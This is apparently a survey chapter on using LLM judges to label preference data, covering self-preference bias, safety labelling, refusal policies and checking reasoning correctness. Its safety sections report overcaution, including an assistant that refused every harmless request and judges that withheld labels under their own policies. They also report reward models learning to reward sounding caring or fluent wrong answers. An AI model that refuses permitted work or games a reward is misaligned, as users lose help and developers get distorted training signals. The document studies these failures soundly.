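Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses over equally good ones from other models, is a likely source of systematic error. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgements of the same responses.

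Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for responses of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

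LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders in 74% of these comparisons. When it compared two equally good answers by other models, it picked a given answer in both orders 43% of the time. The difference of 31 percentage points is its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite bias, at −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. More capable models were not reliably less biased, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use.

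Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove a general preference for certain styles, but it probably doesn't remove all of it. A judge that favours bullet points and uses them heavily would choose its own answers more often than the baseline, even if it couldn't recognise them. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour bullet points whether or not the judge recognised its own answers.

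In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Developers can avoid this effect by hiding the models' names, but that doesn't remove a preference for a familiar style.

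*Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. In UltraFeedback, about 12% of the possible pairs contain one of GPT-4's own responses. GPT-4's response often deserved to win, so self-preference would have changed only some of those labels. But a preference for models that imitate GPT-4's writing could affect many more pairs.

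### Whether a judge's accuracy limits its data

Wang, Zeng and colleagues object that GPT-4's accuracy limits the data it labels, citing its RewardBench score of 86.0%, well below the best reward models trained on human data. But training can average out random errors, so a reward model can become more accurate than its labeller unless it copies every label, and only the labeller's systematic errors set a limit.

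Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5 on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, and on HelpSteer2, which has human labels. The last column averages the five tests in PPE's correctness part. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Training data and model size | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
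| HelpSteer2, 7B | 97.2 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 7B | 97.5 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 64.2 |
| HelpSteer2, 72B | 98.0 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 72B | 97.6 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 96.3 | 68.0 |

The UltraFeedback models average 89.8 and 93.0 on RewardBench, both above GPT-4's 86.0. Averaging out errors is one possible explanation, but the larger model does better with the same labels, so part of its accuracy must come from Qwen2.5's earlier training. Wang, Lin and colleagues also adjusted their scores for length and formatting, so the comparison with GPT-4 is only approximate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a reward model can't be more accurate than the judge that labeled its data.

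The table is also evidence against machine labels being generally weak on safety and reasoning. UltraFeedback leads on Safety at both model sizes and on Reasoning for the smaller model, and its largest deficit is on Chat Hard. But it supplied about 100,000 pairs to HelpSteer2's 7,000 or so, and the two datasets use different prompts and responses, so UltraFeedback's leads can't be attributed to the labels alone.

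The main WorldPM experiment tested what models can learn from a very large number of noisy human labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used readers' votes as labels. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of test.

On adversarial tests, which contain planted errors or polished answers that miss the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On six objective tests, in areas such as maths, code and science, the smallest model didn't improve at all. The middle model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six. More labels therefore helped with correctness only when the starting model was capable enough to learn from them.

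The way the models treated length suggests how this happens. Early in training, they were right on 82% of validation pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where voters had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level while the second kept rising. The models first learned to favor longer answers, then slowly corrected this by learning from the minority of pairs that contradicted it. If a judge always preferred the longer answer, its labels would contain no such pairs.

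WorldPM models of any size did not improve with more training data on the subjective tests, which used Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's ratings and labels from GPT-4. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the loss considerably on the Arena votes and GPT-4's labels but hardly at all on HelpSteer2. This suggests that Arena users and GPT-4 both prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers, and that HelpSteer2's stricter procedures largely kept this preference out of its labels. The models moved away from this preference during training, as they relied less on style. More training data didn't help even after the adjustment, possibly because StackExchange voters also differ from the other labellers in ways unrelated to style.

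## Why safety preferences are hard to label by machine

A judge that prefers the more helpful response will label most chat pairs correctly, but it can systematically mislabel safety pairs, for example by choosing bomb-making instructions over a refusal. To label safety pairs correctly, the judge needs the developers' policy on which requests an assistant should refuse, which can't be inferred from the two responses alone.

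### A preference that changes sign

One prompt in Constitutional AI asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose another user asks how to stop a neighbour from hacking into their own wifi, and that each prompt has two responses, one that gives clear instructions and one that politely refuses.

| Request | Right choice | Judge that rewards helpfulness | Judge that rewards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
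| Break into a neighbour's wifi | Refusal | Instructions (wrong) | Refusal (right) |
| Keep a neighbour out of one's own wifi | Instructions | Instructions (right) | Refusal (wrong) |

On RewardBench, a judge that always prefers the refusal gets a Safety score of 66%, while one that always prefers the helpful answer would get 34%. Neither judge can tell requests that should be refused from those that should be answered, so the 32-point difference comes entirely from the mix of test items.

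A reward model has to learn a preference that depends on the prompt. Let f be 1 if a response refuses and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise. The simplest reward that can handle both requests is

reward = a × f + b × f × h

Refusing should lower the reward when the request is harmless and raise it when the request is harmful. Labels from the helpful judge make refusing lower the reward in both cases, and labels from the cautious judge make it raise the reward in both.

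Correct labels aren't enough if the responses are badly chosen. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a failure at OpenAI. The annotators knew the company's policies and had labelled similar prompts for months, yet the first assistant trained with their data refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal for the annotators to rank low, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones.

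If a reward model scored responses only by whether they refuse, and its training pairs preferred refusals three to one, it would learn to score refusals higher by ln 3, or 1.10, whatever the prompt. Safety pairs made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to bias it toward refusal. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every harmless prompt.

### Helpfulness and safety in one reward model

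Meta avoided part of this conflict in 2023 by training two reward models for its Llama 2 assistants, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It measured each model's percentage accuracy on both kinds of human-labelled pairs.

| Test pairs | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta, safety | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 72.0 | 55.4 |
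| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 71.0 | 74.7 |

The safety model judged helpfulness poorly, but the helpfulness model judged safety almost as well as the safety model did. The training data probably explains much of this difference, because the helpfulness model was also trained on safety pairs, while only 10% of the safety model's data was about helpfulness.

Only 18% of Meta's safety pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%, so most pairs didn't test the boundary between refusing and answering. The safety model's accuracy on Meta's safety pairs rose to 94.3% when annotators had called one response significantly better, so its low overall score comes mainly from pairs where the difference was smaller.

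*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that followed RewardBench, includes many such close calls. Its 1,021 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers cover 12 kinds of harm, and GPT-4 scored responses from 14 models. Some pairs contain two harmless responses, one better than the other. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
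| GPT-4o, as judge | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 69.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7 | 66.3 |

ArmoRM scored 92.2 on RewardBench's Safety category, four points ahead of Starling, but was 13 points behind Starling on RMB's harmlessness pairs. Because GPT-4 labelled the RMB pairs, the test may favour Starling, which learned from GPT-4's rankings, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company. People agreed with GPT-4's harmlessness labels on 78.0% of a sample of RMB pairs, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench's safety labels. Part of that difference arises because RMB includes subtler pairs.

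Ranking all 19 of Zhou and colleagues' models by pairwise accuracy gives a correlation of about +0.69 between helpfulness and harmlessness. Better judges of one are generally better judges of the other, although individual models such as Eurus can be lopsided. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can hardly excel at both, because the two rankings of their top ten models had a correlation of −0.57. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that is mediocre on one goal has to do well on the other to reach the top ten, which tends to produce a negative correlation within that group.

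Reward models' scores also differ widely between kinds of harm, which averages do not show. Most models did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice, and all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual topics, some exceeded 70% while others did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues also found that judge models sometimes gave a neutral verdict because of their own safety policies, which makes those judges least likely to label the pairs that developers most need labelled.

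### How closely judges match people

Agreement between machine and human safety labels ranges from excellent to mediocre in recent comparisons, depending on the kind of harm and the measure. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a GPT-4o mini judge's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 93% of 200 responses. But 13 of its 14 mistakes were unsafe responses labeled safe. It missed 12% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to score some harmful content as safe.

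The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI counsellors, seems to err in the opposite direction. It caught 91 to 95% of the responses that mental health experts considered harmful, and agreed with the experts on 78 to 87% of responses overall. But κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Agreement can be high by chance when one verdict is very common. If a judge and an expert each call 90% of responses harmful at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). High detection with low κ suggests that the judge also flagged many of the responses that experts found acceptable.

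*IndicSafe* (2026) reports a κ of 0.64 between GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators who labelled responses in South Asian languages. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised κ to 0.67. The paper takes the increase as a sign that many disagreements were borderline cases, but an increase of 0.03 is small and leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

LLM judges disagree more about requests for advice than about violent requests. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models to sort prompts into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Each judge labeled at most about 7% of the prompts about violence and similar harms as safe. For prompts about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, the share labeled safe ranged from 13% for Gemma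 3 to 81% for Llama 3.3.

The judges' labels for responses also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 73% of these requests safe but most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A developer who used Haiku to label preference pairs would adopt this policy view, perhaps without noticing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so they can't show which judge was right, but their results show that changing the judge can change the labels on a whole class of prompts.

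Detailed criteria seem to help. *Chain of Risk* (2026) gave two judge models a list of 20 safety principles and compared their 1-to-5 severity scores with those of three people. On final responses, a judge and a person gave the same score 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people did (84.3%). The sample of 80 items was too small to show that the judges were better, but they showed no sign of being worse.

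### Harmlessness without human labels for harm

Two early experiments found that assistants trained with machine labels were more harmless than those trained with human labels. In the first, Constitutional AI, a model chose the less harmful response according to written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to pairs of assistants and pick the better response at each turn, collecting 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness. The workers preferred the assistants trained with machine labels for harm to those trained on HH-RLHF's human labels.

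Much of that advantage may come from a change in the standard. The people who labelled HH-RLHF had picked the more harmful of two responses, so an evasive "I can't answer that" often became the preferred response. For the new comparisons, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it had learned.

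The two assistants also started from different models. Before reinforcement learning, the one that used machine labels had already been trained on answers that a model had criticised and rewritten to be less harmful, and the other had not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the whole method works, but weak evidence that a machine applies the same standard better than people do.

With too much training, the method produced an assistant that added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The reward model had apparently learned to reward answers that sounded caring, whether or not they suited the question.

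The other experiment, the relabelling test by Lee and colleagues, had a fairer design because people and PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs. The assistant trained with machine labels gave harmless responses 12 percentage points more often than the one trained with human labels. Adjusting for response length widened the lead slightly, to 13 points (91% against 78%).

Lee and colleagues asked raters only whether each response was harmless, so an assistant that refused every request would have scored 100%. They chose this measure because many responses were equally safe and so hard to rank, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in harmlessness came at the expense of helpfulness. Solved examples improved the judge's labels only for harmlessness, perhaps because they showed the judge a standard it couldn't infer from the question alone.

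### What written rules add

A general instruction such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm and how an assistant should respond to it. Mu and colleagues replaced it with detailed rules. Their example policy first sorts each prompt into one of three types. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal, a message about wanting to self-harm should get a sympathetic refusal, and a request to classify or summarise harmful text should get an ordinary answer.

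A language model, the grader, then answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it apologises, refuses, criticises the user or provides what the user asked for. The grader's probability for each answer becomes a feature φ, and the total reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights w on constructed examples. For each prompt that called for a refusal, a model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response containing the forbidden content. The rules determined how these were ranked, so nobody had to compare them. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

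On its own, the helpfulness reward model gave similar scores to ideal refusals, flawed refusals and forbidden content. Adding the rules separated the three and ranked them in the right order. Even with narrow questions, the grader has to be capable. The largest one answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

Mu and colleagues compared assistants trained with these rules, human safety labels, or helpfulness data alone. For the first two columns, members of the research team rated responses without seeing which assistant had written them. For the last column, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, evaluated responses to unsafe prompts from WildChat. All figures are percentages.

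| Safety training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | No unsafe content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |
| Human labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |
| Written rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

The paper combines the first two columns into a balanced score, on which the rules reach 97.1 and the human labels 91.7. But the assistant without any safety training also scores higher than the human labels, at 95.8, although it produced the most unsafe content. On WildChat, the rules let through four times as many unsafe responses as the human labels. A developer who worries most about harm could reasonably choose the human labels, but the rules offer a better balance and make it easier to adjust.

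In this experiment, the grader's scores enter reinforcement learning directly, so it doesn't test synthetic preference data in the usual sense. Mu and colleagues chose this design partly because turning rules into preference pairs can lose information, as their missing refusals had shown. When they added the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points, so the rules supplied something the model had not learned from the human data.

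Even with rules, someone has to decide which one applies to each prompt. Mu and colleagues had both people and an automatic classifier sort the prompts into types. People agreed with the classifier on 96% of the prompts it marked for a sympathetic refusal, 90% of those it marked for a brief refusal and 85% of those it marked for an answer. Separating harmful requests from harmless ones remains the least certain step, however precisely the rules describe a good refusal.

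A judge can also get its refusal policy from its starting model. The preference pairs that Wang, Kulikov and colleagues constructed contain no rules about refusals, so the judge trained on them probably caught up on Safety by drawing on its starting model, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Responses from several models

Even with a good policy, a reward model or assistant may learn to recognise who wrote the safe response instead of what makes it safe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less* with six small assistants from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They built preference pairs in several ways from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and trained each assistant on them with DPO.

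They then gave the assistants 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is safer.

| Responses in each pair | Basis of the label | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response, assistant's own | Who wrote it | 64 | 56 | 68 | 56.5 |
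| Larger model's, assistant's own | Who wrote it | 50 | 62 | 68 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o's, assistant's own | Who wrote it | 56 | 52 | 66 | 53.8 |
| From six small models | Reward model | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Dataset's original pairs | Human annotation | 27 | 25 | 41 | 25.7 |
| From all eleven models | Reward model | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Assistant's own only | Reward model | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14.3 |

Each of the six assistants was safest when trained on pairs made only from its own responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that mixing responses from different models makes the chosen and rejected responses too easy to tell apart. When GPT-4o's responses were marked as chosen, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. The assistant could therefore satisfy the training objective by imitating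 GPT-4o's style. Attack rates were lowest with pairs that were moderately hard for the classifier to separate.

The experiments did not identify the cue. Matching response lengths lowered the attack rate from 51% to 49%, removing odd formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt raised it to 53%. Either the cue is subtler than these or something else is responsible.

Another possible explanation is how the pairs were labelled. The three worst methods selected the chosen response by its source, without checking that it was safer. Even when the assistant properly refused a harmful request, its refusal was labelled as the rejected response, which could teach it to stop refusing. Among the methods that used a reward model for labelling, which avoids this problem, the assistant's own responses still do better than the eleven-model pool (14.3% against 22.2%). Mixing models therefore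 probably does some harm, but the much larger gap between these methods and the worst three may have more to do with labelling.

The paper's results show no gain on general tasks from using responses from several models, although its summary also claims one. On five tests of knowledge and common sense, the assistant trained on its own responses and the one trained on the eleven-model pool had the same average score, to the nearest point, for every starting model. These tests probably can't detect much, because 10,000 preference pairs rarely change a model's knowledge, whereas the attack test measures the behaviour the pairs were meant to teach. The contrast between general tasks and safety may therefore reflect the choice of tests.

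The safety measure includes no harmless requests, so an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. In one example, the prompt asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, and the assistant only describes one "written in an unspecified programming language". GPT-4o gave this useless answer the maximum score for harm. A second measure, which checks for standard refusal phrases, put the attack rate for one Mistral assistant at 90%, while GPT-4o put it at 4%. Evidently, an assistant can avoid harmful content without using those phrases, so an automatic labeller that relies on them would mark many safe responses as unsafe.

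### Whose judgement is the standard

Comparing machine labels with human ones assumes that people agree on what is safe. *DICES Dataset* (2023) tests this assumption with more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers recruited raters of different genders, ethnic groups and ages, and they treat disagreement between raters as information instead of averaging it away. They acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from careless rating or badly designed questions.

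The choice of raters can reverse a label. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another consider a response unsafe. If the pool draws equally from both groups, 55% of raters will call the response unsafe, so the majority label is "unsafe". If only three in ten raters come from the first group, the figure drops to 45% and the label becomes "safe", even though no rater has changed their mind or made a mistake. A machine labeler that perfectly reproduced the first pool's majority label would therefore appear wrong against the second pool's.

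A soft label can keep some of this information by recording the 55%, but the reward model still gives each response a single score. Another approach is to ask a judge to take a particular group's point of view. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) does this for AI-generated images, with a separate judge for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. It also gives some judges examples of human ratings. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) instead builds the differences into 43,050 prompts. Both methods make it clearer whose view a label represents, but developers still have to choose between conflicting views.

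People can also agree that an assistant should refuse but disagree about how. User studies reviewed in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that people generally prefer refusals that explain themselves and offer alternatives. Models often explain their refusals in a way that blames the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used a GPT-5.5 judge to label 3,200 responses, found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds. If a judge model has the same tendency, its preference labels could reinforce it.

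Two careful policies can require opposite labels. In Constitutional AI, the revised answer to a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi calls this an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. Anthropic told its evaluators to prefer such an explanation to a bare refusal. Under OpenAI's example policy, the assistant should briefly apologise and say it can't help, and criticism of the request counts against a response. A judge that faithfully followed one company's rules would probably disagree with the other's labels for these two responses. A dataset can therefore lose points on a safety benchmark because its developers wanted a different kind of assistant, even if every label is correct under their own policy.

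## Why reasoning preferences depend on checking correctness

A preference label for reasoning is only as good as the labeller's checking. In most reasoning pairs, one response is correct and the other isn't, so the labeller has to find the error. The labeller doesn't need a policy for this, because companies can reasonably disagree about how an assistant should refuse a request but not about whether a sum is right. Two solutions may agree on every step but one, and a labeller who misses that step has little to go on except style and confidence.

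### One pair and three labellers

Suppose a user asks, "A cyclist rides 30 km to the coast at 30 km/h and returns at 10 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip?" The first response has a heading, defines an average, calculates (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 km/h, and adds that this is plausible because it lies between the two speeds. The second response is a single line, "1 hour out, 3 hours back, 60 km in 4 hours: 15 km/h." The second response is correct. The first adds and divides correctly, but it gives both speeds equal weight even though the cyclist spends three times as long at the slower one.

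A judge model without a reference answer has to solve the problem or notice the false step. Let s be the probability that it does, and w the probability that it picks the fluent response when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − w)

If the judge finds the error 60% of the time and otherwise guesses (w = 0.5), it labels 80% of such pairs correctly. If it instead picks the fluent response 90% of the time when it misses the error (w = 0.9), its accuracy drops to 64%. A weaker judge with s = 0.3 and the same bias labels only 37% correctly. A reward model trained on many of the weaker judge's labels would learn to prefer fluent responses that contain errors.

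A program given the correct answer, 15, only has to check the final number in each response, so it labels the pair correctly however persuasive the first response is. But it would also accept a solution that gets 15 by luck, by halving 30 because the trip has two legs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that correct answers with invalid reasoning are very rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. This may not hold for harder problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses a specially calibrated judge to look for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to contest problems and even harder ones.

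A maths teacher would look for the faulty step and could explain that equal distances don't take equal times. The teacher could also compare two responses that both reach 15 and reject the one that got there by luck. This takes longer than checking only the final number, and the label depends partly on the instructions. A teacher told to reward clear explanations might hesitate over a correct one-line answer.

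A correct label doesn't prove that the labeller found the error, since guessing between two responses works half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' written criticisms with those of the people who labelled HelpSteer3-Preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's criticism was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose the same response as the annotators, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed in 34%. However, a language model made these comparisons, and some of the "flawed" criticisms may have been valid points that the annotators left out of their one or two sentences.

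### How well models judge correctness

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. GPT-4o answered difficult questions several times, a program graded the answers, and the researchers kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. They removed answers that had failed only because of their formatting, which could have been a clue, like the boxed answers in RewardBench. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), logical reasoning (98), maths (56) and code (42).

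Judging was about as hard as solving. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. All four models in this experiment were better at judging maths than at solving it, but worse at judging code. This is evidence against relying on a model to recognise better answers than it can write, at least for hard questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to judges, though, because Tan and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders, so a judge that guessed separately each time would score 25%.

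Models also had trouble judging their own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64.3% on pairs built from GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on pairs built from its own. Those pairs come only from questions Claude answered inconsistently, so they don't show how well it judges its answers in general. But a developer who has a model label its own right and wrong attempts will rely on its judgment for many such questions.

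Liu, Zeng and colleagues later compared such judges with their own reward models. The figures are percentage accuracies, and the average weights each category equally.

| Model | Average | Code | Maths | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 59.5 | 75.0 | 54.1 | 50.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.2 | 100 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 67.5 |

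o3-mini, a small reasoning model run at high effort, improved on GPT-4o mostly in code and logic. The Skywork classifier, which has only 8 billion parameters and writes no reasoning, beat GPT-4o by 20 points and scored higher than o3-mini on knowledge. A reward model can therefore learn a lot about correctness from preference pairs. Not all do, since ArmoRM averaged only 59.7 despite its high Reasoning score on RewardBench. If every pair counts equally, GPT-4o scores 56.6%, the Skywork model 78.6% and o3-mini 80.9%.

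Newer judges do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide range of them on the same 350 pairs, running the reasoning models below at low effort.

| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 87.4 |
| JEV | No | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 76.0 |
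| GPT-4.1 | No | 71.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 71.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | No | 71.1 |

Li and colleagues showed each pair in only one order, so guessing gives 50% and scores are higher than under the original rule. This scoring difference can't explain all of the progress, though. If a judge has accuracy a in each order, it must be right in both orders on at least 2a − 1 of the pairs. For GPT-6 Astra, that minimum is 86%, above o3-mini's 80.9%. GPT-6 Astra also chose the right answer in 88% of 400 correctness pairs from PPE, where the best reward model in 2024 scored 69%.

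The old limit therefore no longer holds for the strongest reasoning models, but it still affects judges that don't work out the answer. JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any text, came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality and refusals. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. Wrong labels don't explain the gap on JudgeBench. A member of the research team, who didn't know the judges' verdicts, sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of the 69 pairs where the two judges disagreed and with JEV on one.

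A judge's accuracy depends on the kind of error as well as the subject. Both judges scored 99 to 100% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the text. On JudgeBench's code pairs, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scored 21 points lower than the other judge. So a high score on RewardBench's code pairs is weak evidence that a current judge can label difficult programs.

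Models still struggle to detect invented facts in free text without a reference to check against. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels for invented facts on only 56% of 200 general responses, close to guessing, though its average reported confidence was 96%. Some of those labels may be wrong, because Li and colleagues found many bad labels in another part of the same dataset.

### Constructed pairs and relevance

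Wang, Kulikov and colleagues constructed their pairs without having to find errors. For the cyclist, the altered question might be "What is the average speed of someone who rides for an hour at 30 km/h and an hour at 10 km/h?" A good response is that the rider covers 40 km in 2 hours, so the average is 20 km/h. This becomes the rejected response to the original question. A judge can reject it without calculation, because it describes two one-hour rides and the user asked about two 30 km rides.

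A response with an ordinary mistake describes the user's trip correctly but reasons badly about it. A judge trained on constructed pairs mainly learns to check relevance by comparing the response with the request, and gets much less practice at finding a faulty step. The chosen response can also be wrong. If the model had answered the original question with 20 km/h, both responses would give the same wrong number and the label would reward only relevance.

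This may explain the gap of about four points on Reasoning that remained after several rounds of training. The hypothesis fits the gains well, since training raised Chat Hard far more than Reasoning. But the constructed pairs and HelpSteer2 also have different prompts, which could also explain the gap.

The judge trained on answer-checked school maths scored 1.4 points higher on Reasoning than the judge trained on constructed reasoning pairs, but 11.8 points lower on Chat Hard. The two kinds of training pair evidently have different effects. However, this comparison only partly tests whether checking answers improves reasoning judgments, because the Reasoning difference is too small to rule out chance and could have come from the maths prompts rather than the labels.

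Relevance can also be hard to judge. Li and colleagues found that JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 18 points on pairs in which the rejected response answers a different but similar instruction. Constructed pairs may therefore teach some careful reading that also helps with maths and code. However, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues kept any written judgement that reached the right verdict, even if its reasoning was poor, which could reduce this benefit.

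A better test would use one set of maths and coding prompts with chosen responses that a program has verified. One judge would train on rejected responses to altered questions, and the other on a model's failed attempts at the original questions. The researchers would match the rejected responses for length and format, and repeat the training with several random seeds. If the hypothesis is right, failed attempts would give higher scores on JudgeBench and on RewardBench's maths and code, while altered questions would help more on Chat Hard. If the two judges did equally well on maths and code, the prompts would be a more likely cause of the original gap. A third version, with unverified chosen responses, would show how much harm wrong chosen answers do.

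### Specialist labels for science and code

Human specialists can look for faulty steps even when there is no reference answer. Specialists labelled 4,918 pairs on science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) and 8,857 on code for HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry classifiers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different parts of the dataset and report top scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, each about ten points above the best reward models in the original benchmark papers.

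These scores belong to two different classifiers. The one that led on RM-Bench was trained only on the multilingual pairs, so its lead can't have come from the specialist STEM and code labels. It relied less on length than the classifier trained on the English pairs. When the wrong response became longer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English classifier's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%.

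The table shows how the choice of training pairs affected scores in maths and code.

| Training pairs | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, maths | JudgeBench, code | JudgeBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and code | 84.5 | 69.3 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| General only | 79.8 | 63.1 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 79.9 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 71.4 | 65.5 | 83.9 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
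| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 66.8 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 74.1 | 63.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 68.6 |

The combined English pairs did best overall on JudgeBench, but neither the STEM pairs nor the code pairs clearly improved results in their own subject. STEM pairs alone were no better for maths than general pairs. Code pairs alone scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's code questions, the same as HelpSteer2-Preference, which has almost no code. Each code question counts for 2.4 points, so the 12-point range in code scores represents only five questions.

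Removing one part at a time from the full dataset gives slightly stronger evidence that the STEM labels help. Without them, the RM-Bench maths score fell from 82.7 to 75.8, but it also fell, to 74.1, without the general pairs. Removing the code pairs raised the code score from 66.1 to 68.4.

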